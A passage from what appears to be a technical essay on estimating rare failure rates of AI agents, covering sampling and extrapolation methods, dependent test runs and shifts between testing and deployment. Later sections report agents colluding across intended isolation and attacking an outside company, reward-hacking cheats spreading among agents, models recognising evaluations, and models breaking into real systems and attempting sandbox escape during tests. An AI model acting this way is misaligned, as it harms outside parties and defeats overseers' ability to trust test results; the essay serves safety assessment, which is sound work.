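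Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its text. Each stage requires the target token to come closer to being the model's most likely next token. The program moves the copies within a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so errors in the fit carry over into the estimate.

On Wu and Hilton's test problem, importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of different activations, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that this method did worse than splitting overall when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but better when they penalised underestimates more heavily. A method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice for a safety decision, but overestimating on test problems does not guarantee that its estimates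 will be upper bounds in other cases.

### Extrapolating from the tail

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, measures a failure where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. It compares a model before safety fine-tuning, M, with the same model afterwards, N. For each possible next token $u$ after the text $h$, it defines a family of models by

$$\log P_\alpha(u\mid h)=\log P_M(u\mid h)+\alpha\,[\log P_M(u\mid h)-\log P_N(u\mid h)]-\log Z.$$

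Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values push the model further from the fine-tuning, so it fails more often. $Z$ makes the probabilities add to 1.

In the experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate was close to a straight line in α until failures became common. ALE chooses a setting α* on this line, counts the failures there, and works out the line's slope $s$ from the token probabilities of those failures. The estimate for any other setting β is

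$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}.$$

In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 2, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be about two in a million. If it were 2.2, the estimate would be a third as large, because extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the slope.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was 31% too high on the task where importance sampling was 77 times too low, but it was eight times too low on another task. ALE doesn't require the amplified model to produce every kind of failure, but it does assume that the line stays straight outside the measured range.

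In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate to forecast the highest of these probabilities among many more queries.

The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

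$$\psi(n)=-\log(-\log Q(n)),$$

and assume that the score rises in a straight line with $\log n$ once $n$ is large. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is one in 1.2 million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 22,000. Their negative logarithms are 14 and 10. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by 10/14, which gives 7.1 for 10,000 queries and 5.1 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about one in 160.

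Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, this was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating any answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

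Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer would contain the harmful sentence, for up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. They could warn a developer about failures that a small test has not yet produced. However, the forecasts have no confidence intervals, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

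The line's forecast can also be wrong even if the questions don't change. Suppose one office request in 50,000 uses an old mailing list, and the agent always leaks when it does. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing no such request, and the other requests provide no evidence about how the agent handles the old list. Among 100,000 requests, about two would use the list and cause a leak, regardless of the forecast.

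### A certain lower bound from the tree of outputs

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by adding up the probabilities of harmful outputs. For a fixed prompt, the possible outputs form a tree. Each branch from the root is a possible first token, each branch from there is a possible second token, and so on. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

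Suppose the office agent starts its reply by attaching a file with probability 0.01, and then picks a confidential contract with probability 0.02. If this already counts as a leak, the whole branch is harmful, and it contributes 0.0002. If the search finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.00003, the risk for this prompt is at least 0.00023. Unexplored branches can only add to it. In general,

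$$\sum_{y\in F}P(y\mid x)\le p,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $F$ is the set of harmful branches found, none of which lies inside another. The inequality holds with certainty, so no confidence level is needed. It relies only on the computed token probabilities and on the checker that labels outputs as harmful.

The tree is far too large to search completely. To decide where to look, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and compute the difference between the average internal activations of the two groups. This gives a direction $v$ that tends to indicate harm. Each partial output $y$ then gets a score,

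$$f(y)=\left(\frac{b}{\operatorname{len}(y)}+\sum_{l}\cos\big(v,r^{(l)}(y)\big)\right)P(y\mid x),$$

where $r^{(l)}(y)$ is the model's activation at layer $l$, and $b$ is a constant that encourages the search to explore short outputs. The program repeatedly extends the output with the highest score by its most probable next tokens. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower, but still true.

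The experiments covered seven combinations of prompt and model, using three models and answers of up to 128 tokens. Each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens in total. The table shows four of the results at temperature 1.0, with each token sampled from the model's ten most probable.

| Model and topic of the request | Harmful share of samples | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
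|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0–26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 | 0–5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4–20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 4.7% | 0.6–16.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, the tree search found harmful answers where sampling found none. With Phi-4, the search found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which the model gave harmful answers. A developer could use such a discovery to retrain the model. In the last two rows, harmful answers were common, and a handful of samples gave a far more informative lower bound than the tree search did. For the bank robbery request, the tree search's bound was about 20 million times smaller than the share of sampled answers that were harmful.

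Such a lower bound can prove that a model is too risky. Llama 3.2 3B would certainly exceed a limit of one in 100 million for the explosives request. But the bound can't show whether the model would meet a limit of one in 1,000, because the true probability could be anywhere from 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ upwards. Phi-4's bound of zero at temperature 0.2 means only that the search found no harmful branch.

Proving that a model is safe requires an upper bound, and for that the search must account for the harmless outputs:

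$$p\le 1-\sum_{y\in S}P(y\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the set of finished outputs that the checker has labelled harmless. This is much harder. One harmful beginning settles every output that starts with it, but a harmless beginning settles nothing, because the next token may be the one that causes harm. If no token in a 128-token answer had a probability above 0.9, no answer could have a probability above 1.4 in a million. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 would then take at least 700,000 finished answers. Computing BEAVER's upper bounds also gets harder as answers get longer. A shortcut would be a proof that no continuation of a given beginning can be harmful, for instance because the software prevents the agent from sending anything after that point.

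### From single answers to runs with tools

None of the experiments above involved an agent that calls tools. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with agents that might delete a database or leak data, but their tests used texts of at most 50 tokens. Jones and colleagues used single answers and multiple-choice questions, and the other experiments used short stories, short pieces of code and answers to single prompts.

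In a run with tools, the probability of what happens depends on the environment as well as the model:

$$P(\text{run})=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

At step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $a_t$ is what the agent writes or does, and $o_t$ is what comes back from the mailbox, a file search or a colleague. The model supplies $\pi$, but nobody can look up $E$.

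Importance sampling can work without $E$ if the original agent and the proposal would face the same environment, because $E$ then cancels in the weight. But this makes only the agent's own mistakes more frequent. If the company also wants hostile mail in half of its test runs, it has to know how often such mail arrives in actual use. If it assumes a share of 1%, the weight for those runs includes a factor of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the real share is 20%, the factor should be 0.4, so the company underestimates the contribution of hostile mail by a factor of 20. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates the risk per turn across a large population of users, makes the share of hostile users an adjustable setting.

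Long runs also make the weights less stable. An office run of 300 tool calls might contain 30,000 tokens written by the agent. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.02, the logarithm of the whole run's weight has a standard deviation of about 3.5. A run one standard deviation above the mean then has about 1,000 times the weight of a run one standard deviation below it.

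Splitting doesn't need $E$ or weights from token probabilities, so it is the most natural of these methods for an agent. To use it, the company must be able to pause a run and copy the whole office, including its mail, files and permissions. It can do this in a simulation, but it can't copy a live outside service or a colleague. The company also needs a way to recognise that a run is getting closer to a leak.

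Forecasting from the tail would require an elicitation probability for each office task. Without $E$, the company has to estimate that probability by running the task repeatedly. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 runs, and a task that leaks once in 10,000 runs would most likely show no leak in its 100 runs.

The output tree requires the reply probabilities from $E$ at every tool call, because each possible reply starts a new branch. If the company overestimates these probabilities, its lower bound may be false. The company could fix every reply in advance and search only the agent's choices, but the bound would then apply only to an office that always gives those replies.

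## When test runs depend on one another

At 95% confidence, 3,000 runs without a leak support a risk bound of one in 1,000 only if the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability of a leak in another. An agent's runs often influence one another, or their results share a cause. Runs without a leak then provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, and sometimes far less.

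### How runs become dependent

Many test suites consist of a few templates, each repeated with small changes. A company might write 100 office requests and run each one 30 times, but repetitions of the same request tend to end the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when prompts were repeated with different random seeds, models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of only 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

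Runs may also share memory or files. If the office agent adds a client's private address to a shared list of authorised recipients, later runs that consult the list may send confidential files to that address.

Shared tools have a similar effect. Suppose the staff directory breaks down on 1% of days, and the agent leaks in 10% of its runs on those days and never on others. Its average risk is one in 1,000, so 3,000 independent runs would miss the problem only 5% of the time. But if the company does all 3,000 runs on one day, there is a 99% chance that the directory is working and the test misses the problem. Even 100 runs on each of 30 days would miss it 74% of the time.

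Agents that exchange messages or build on each other's work can also pass on unsafe behaviour, so that one leak makes others more likely.

Sharing the same model weights doesn't by itself make the test runs of an agent's copies dependent, just as tossing the same coin repeatedly doesn't make the tosses dependent. Suppose one request in 1,000 uses an old mailing list, and the agent always leaks when it handles such a request. If the company draws each test task separately from real requests, every run has the same chance of a leak whatever happened in the others, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it draws only 100 requests and repeats each 30 times, that chance falls to about 10% because of how the tasks were chosen, since the weights are the same in both tests.

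Shared weights matter more after launch, because anyone who finds the blind spot can exploit it in every copy. A mail filter built on the same model may also have the blind spot.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of related runs, such as the 30 runs of one template, a cluster. The correlation within clusters, ρ, is 0 if two runs of the same template are no more alike than any other two runs, and 1 if they always have the same result. With $n$ runs in clusters of $m$, the effective sample size is

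$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 templates, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same template, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent runs (3,000/15.5). If the test finds no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is then about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 when two models repeated tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. These correlations are for correct answers, and leaks may be more or less correlated. But even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a test's effective sample size is only 29% of its nominal size.

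The formula is an approximation. It corrects the variance of an average, and Kaur describes putting the result into a formula for independent runs as a first-order heuristic. The exact bound depends on how the risk varies between templates, and very different patterns can have the same correlation:

- If about 3% of templates are dangerous and leak in half of their runs, the correlation is about 0.5. The bound is 1.5%, as the formula suggests.
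- If the risk varies smoothly between templates according to a beta distribution, which is the approach Kaur prefers, the bound is about 0.75%.
- If one template in 1,000 always leaks and the others leak in one run in 1,000, the correlation is again about 0.5, but the bound is only 0.19%.

The approximation is therefore conservative in this example, provided the company knows the correlation. The company can't estimate the correlation from a test without leaks, because all the results are the same. It has to use other tests, such as tests of an older version of the agent that did leak.

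Published results often lack the information needed for any such correction. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can use the card to estimate the share of prompts that can produce such a response, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of responses that are worse than a refusal. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models, and none describes how far the results depend on one another.

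### When one failure follows another

Failures can also come in a series, with no fixed clusters. Software may receive a succession of similar inputs that it can't handle, or a first failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent this with a model that Klotz introduced in 1973. It is a Markov chain with two states, success and failure, and two parameters. The overall probability of failure is $x$, and the probability that a failure is followed by another is $\lambda$. To keep the overall rate at $x$, the probability of a failure after a success has to be $(1-\lambda)x/(1-x)$. The probability that all $n$ tests succeed is therefore

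$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda=x$, a failure does not make another more likely on the next run, and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. An agent that leaks in one run in 1,000 then has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 runs. If a leak is followed by another with probability 0.9, an agent with the same overall leak rate has a 74% chance of passing.

The agent's overall risk is the same in both cases, but in the second the leaks come in bursts that average ten leaks each, and a new burst starts only about once in 10,000 runs. Most tests of 3,000 runs therefore contain no leaks, and the company would need about 30,000 runs to reduce the agent's chance of passing to 5%. If $\lambda$ is 1, every run repeats the first result, so the agent passes with probability 99.9%, however long the test is.

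In this simple model, each run depends directly only on the one before, and the strength of the dependence never changes. Salako and Zhao note that it can't represent failures that recur at certain times or a software update that changes the pattern. The model would also be a poor fit for an office agent whose runs all read the same corrupted file.

### Confidence that rises and then falls

The company can't use the formula directly because it doesn't know $\lambda$. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. An assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as being 75% confident that the risk is at most one in 10,000. Many probability distributions are consistent with those beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

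In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they apply the method to assessors who can state only a few such beliefs. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the risk is at most $g$, and φ the probability that the results are positively correlated. After $n$ safe runs, the lowest justified confidence that the risk is below ε is, to a very close approximation,

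$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta-\varphi)(1-\varepsilon)^n+\varphi(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For the office agent, let θ be 75%, $g$ one in 10,000, and ε one in 1,000. The table shows the confidence that the agent's risk is below one in 1,000. In the last column, $g$ is 0 instead, which means the assessor is 75% confident that the agent can't leak at all.

| Safe runs | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, agent may be unable to leak |
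|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 3,600 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 94% |

With a 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero, even though every run was safe. Each term in the denominator corresponds to one explanation for the safe runs. The agent may be good, with a risk of one in 10,000. It may be slightly over the limit and lucky in independent runs. Or it may be over the limit in a test that gives the same result every time, perhaps because the tasks are too easy or the judge misses leaks.

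At first, confidence rises because safe runs mainly rule out luck. But even a good agent should leak eventually, and it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a leak. A test that can't reveal leaks produces 30,000 safe results as readily as 30, so it gradually becomes the most likely explanation. Salako and Zhao proved that if the assessor rules out a risk of exactly zero, any suspicion that runs are positively correlated, however small, eventually reduces confidence to zero. Suspicion of negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, has practically no effect.

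A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is about one in 21,000. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about their independence, the bound rises to one in ten.

This doesn't mean the company should stop testing early to protect its confidence. The calculation gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and those beliefs don't rule out that the test is useless. More runs of the same test can't settle whether it is useless, but other evidence can.

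One kind of evidence is an argument that the system may be free of faults. A system that can't fail would also pass every test, so confidence no longer falls sharply, as the last column of the table shows. Salako and Zhao have in mind simple protection systems for nuclear reactors. Nobody could credibly make this argument about a language model, though it might hold for a small program that controls what the model can send.

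A few failures during the test can also help, because perfectly correlated runs would either all fail or all succeed. After some failures, a long series of successes can bring confidence close to certainty, but each failure requires many more tests. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt φ is at least as large as θ, however, confidence stays at zero. The benefit also depends on the Klotz model's single measure of correlation. In practice, one detected leak shows that the judge can recognise that kind of leak but may still miss others.

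The most useful evidence for an office agent would address the doubts directly. Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a model known to have the problem. The company could run the same test on an agent it had deliberately made leaky. If that agent also passed, the safe results would be no evidence of safety. The assessor could justify a smaller φ if the test reliably caught the leaky agent. Lowering φ from 5% to 1% raises the peak in the example from 90% to 97.5%.

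Beliefs that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. A company that has bounded the risk per run therefore has to repeat the calculation if it wants to predict its next million runs.

### Agents that influence one another

Agents in test runs that are meant to be separate sometimes communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines an incident during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By working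 together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

The whole incident, with its 700 runs, is closer to a single observation of whether such a group will organise itself than to 700 independent failures. It would also be a mistake to count a week without incident, with the same number of agents, as thousands of independent successes.

It is less clear how far the agents changed one another's behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. METR also found that those agents had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some of the correlation may therefore come from a shared cause.

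Controlled experiments can separate influence from shared causes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions were to report the task if it was impossible and not to write code to fool the test. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

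Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted a record and changed one feature at a time to rule out other causes. Marking the same cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

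Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

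The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work, or whether leaks would spread the same way.

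Testing agents one at a time can give the wrong answer for a team. The agents' behaviour changed once they shared their work, even though the weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. A bound from 3,000 isolated runs of the office agent would not cover 3,000 agents that read each other's drafts, even if the isolated runs were independent.

### Restoring independence or counting fewer units

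Vaid's experiments suggest that resetting the office and the agent's memory before every run makes the runs less dependent on one another. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. But a reset doesn't remove a shared outage or a repeated template, and METR's findings show that agents may communicate even when the developer believes they are isolated.

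Fresh tasks are usually better than more repetitions. With $k$ tasks and a total of $B$ runs, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives the variance of the average result as

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. For a fixed number of runs, only the first term depends on the choice of $k$, so the company should use as many different tasks as it can. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Fresh tasks can still be related, for example if one model wrote them all, and they may differ from the tasks in deployment.

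If the company has to use clusters, it can calculate clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds a term to the usual formula for each pair of results in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of run $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one, as large as it would be with a ninth as many independent questions.

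This method fails when no run leaks, which is the case that matters most for a safety guarantee. Every score then equals the average, so both standard errors are zero. The method is also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on the cultural values of language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. In simulations of small clustered tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

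Treating each template as one trial avoids these problems. If none of 100 templates leaks in any of its 30 runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of such templates would leak in 30 runs. The risk per run can't be higher than that share, so it is also at most 3%. This is twice the bound from the effective sample size, but the company doesn't have to estimate the correlation. It does have to draw the templates independently from the tasks it wants to cover. If one employee wrote all 100, the templates may share the same omissions.

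The same reasoning applies when people attack the agent to test it. Kaur notes that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

When agents work together, each group has to count as a single test run. If 12 independent groups, the same number as Vaid's networks, ran without a leak, they would support an upper bound of only 22% on the probability of a leak in a group. A bound of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 groups without a leak, or 768,000 agents in groups of 256. Even then, the company would know only that groups with leaks are rare, and all 256 agents might leak in a group that has one.

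## When the environment is not known

A safety bound, whether it comes from independent test runs or from a model, holds in use only if the company knows the environment where its agent will work. If the company is slightly wrong about that environment, it can calculate how much the error matters.

### How errors in a model add up

Suppose the company has a Markov chain of its office with slightly wrong probabilities. Total variation measures the error in a state $s$:

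$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\left|P_{\text{model}}(s,s')-P_{\text{real}}(s,s')\right|.$$

Let η be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, across all states the agent can reach.

Imagine the model and the real office running side by side from the same starting state. As long as they are in the same state, a standard construction draws their next states together so that they differ with probability at most η. The chance that they separate at some point in T steps is then at most $1-(1-\eta)^T$. If they never separate, either both contain a leak or neither does. The two leak probabilities therefore satisfy

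$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{model}}|\le 1-(1-\eta)^T\le T\eta.$$

With 200 steps and η = 0.001, the computed risk could be wrong by up to 0.2. To keep the error under one in 10,000, η must be at most 5 in 10 million. By the same calculation, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, an agent proven safe on it for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

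The error can come close to this limit. If the real office can leak with probability 0.001 at every step in a way the modeller left out, the calculated risk is zero when the true risk over 200 steps is 18%. Many errors do less damage because they concern moves that have little to do with leaks. An interval model can take this into account, but only for uncertainties the modeller included.

An accuracy of 5 in 10 million is very hard to establish by observation. To rule out a single omitted outcome at that level with 95% confidence, the company would have to observe one state about 6 million times without seeing that outcome. η is larger when states merge different histories, because it has to cover the worst history. In the earlier example, with a leak probability of 0.002 in the chain and 0.101 after hostile mail, η is about 0.099, and Tη reaches 1 after about ten steps.

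### When deployment differs from the test

For sampled runs, the corresponding question is how much more often each situation occurs after launch than it did in the test. Let $Q(x)$ be the share of situation $x$ in the test and $D(x)$ its share in deployment. If the agent's risk $p(x)$ in each situation stays the same, then

$$p_{\text{deploy}}=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)\,p(x)\le R\,p_{\text{test}},\qquad R=\max_x\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

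Suppose hostile mail appeared in 1% of test runs but appears in 20% of runs after launch. R is then 20, and a tested bound of one in 1,000 becomes one in 50. The company would have needed about 60,000 safe test runs, instead of 3,000, to support a bound of one in 1,000 after launch.

It could have done better by planning for the change. If half of the test runs contain hostile mail and half don't, R can't exceed 2 whatever the mix is later, so about 6,000 safe runs are enough. A company that doesn't know how common a dangerous situation will be should therefore make that situation far more common in testing than it expects it to be in use.

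This works only for situations the company has thought of. If $Q(x)$ is zero, no finite ratio exists, and the test provides no bound on the risk in that situation. When a share $s$ of deployment consists of situations that never occurred in the test, the best available bound is $R\,p_{\text{test}}+s$, where $R$ is taken over the remaining situations. If 1% of the office agent's work is new, no number of safe test runs can bring the overall bound below 1%.

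The agent may itself cause such changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. Its record may no longer apply if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will shift, because using powerful AI creates new situations. In the office, colleagues who come to trust the agent may give it more sensitive work than it had during the test.

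### Attackers choose the input

Attackers pose a different problem from a changing mix of mail because they look for inputs on which the agent fails and send them on purpose. Suppose one in 100 million possible messages makes the office agent forward a confidential contract. A test that draws messages at random will almost certainly miss it, and the average risk is tiny, but an attacker who finds the message can cause a leak every time they send it.

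Against attackers, the company needs a bound on

$$\max_{x\in A}p(x),$$

where $A$ is the set of everything an attacker could send. An average over inputs does not limit this maximum. Even a bound on the maximum applies only to one attempt. If the best attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can try it in 300 separate runs, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 95%.

The company could hire people to attack the agent, but if they fail, that is evidence only about attackers with similar skill, time and information. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for several months before release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

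A Markov decision process can cover all attackers by allowing hostile text to make the agent do anything its tools permit. But the maximum leak probability for the four-state office is then 10%, or 100% if a hostile message can also make the agent open files. To get a useful number, the company has to restrict what the attacker can send or what the agent can do.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often do this, and measures how reliably each model recognises evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment in at least some layers. This alone doesn't show that a model acts on the distinction.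 But the paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

When we calculate the frequency ratio R, we count whether a run looks like a test as part of the situation. If every test run looks like a test and no real run does, the test never puts the agent in a deployment situation, and R is infinite.

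Test results are also weaker evidence if the agent recognises only some of its tests. Suppose the office agent recognises 90% of its test runs and never leaks in those, whatever it would do in real work. Only 300 of 3,000 safe runs are evidence about deployment, and they support an upper bound on the leak rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. The company can't make this correction with confidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

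### A simulation with real internet access

A model may also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

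Anthropic analysed these incidents in September. In each exercise, the model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted a record.

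In these incidents, the evaluators were wrong about their own environment, although they had designed it and could inspect it. Any safety bound that assumed an isolated network would have been invalid, and nobody would have known until the later search. Anthropic's earlier tests had also never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, so $Q(x)$ in the frequency ratio was zero for such an exercise.

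It is less clear what the models believed. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, its actions hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission.

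Anthropic then recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic therefore doubts how far the results apply to real environments. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so 82% probably overstates the rate even for this kind of exercise. Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

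### Changes after the test

A test's results apply only to the agent tested, even if the test is perfectly representative. Anthropic tested eight of its models on the recreated exercise and on other tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
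|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, harmful actions became more common and escape attempts less common. These scenarios are designed to provoke failures, and Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact order of the models. But the differences are far too large for a company that upgrades to assume that a bound for the old version holds for the new one.

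Small changes in wording can matter just as much. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points where it was dealing with the real company, the model continued to act against the company in about 69% of cases. Adding a notice to the system's output that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A company that dropped such a sentence while shortening a prompt could make the agent much more dangerous.

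A new tool creates situations that could not have occurred in earlier runs. If the office agent gains access to a shared calendar, it can leak a client's name in a meeting title, and the old test gives no bound on the probability of such a leak. Whenever the company changes the model, prompt or tools, it needs new runs or an argument that the change cannot affect leaks.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

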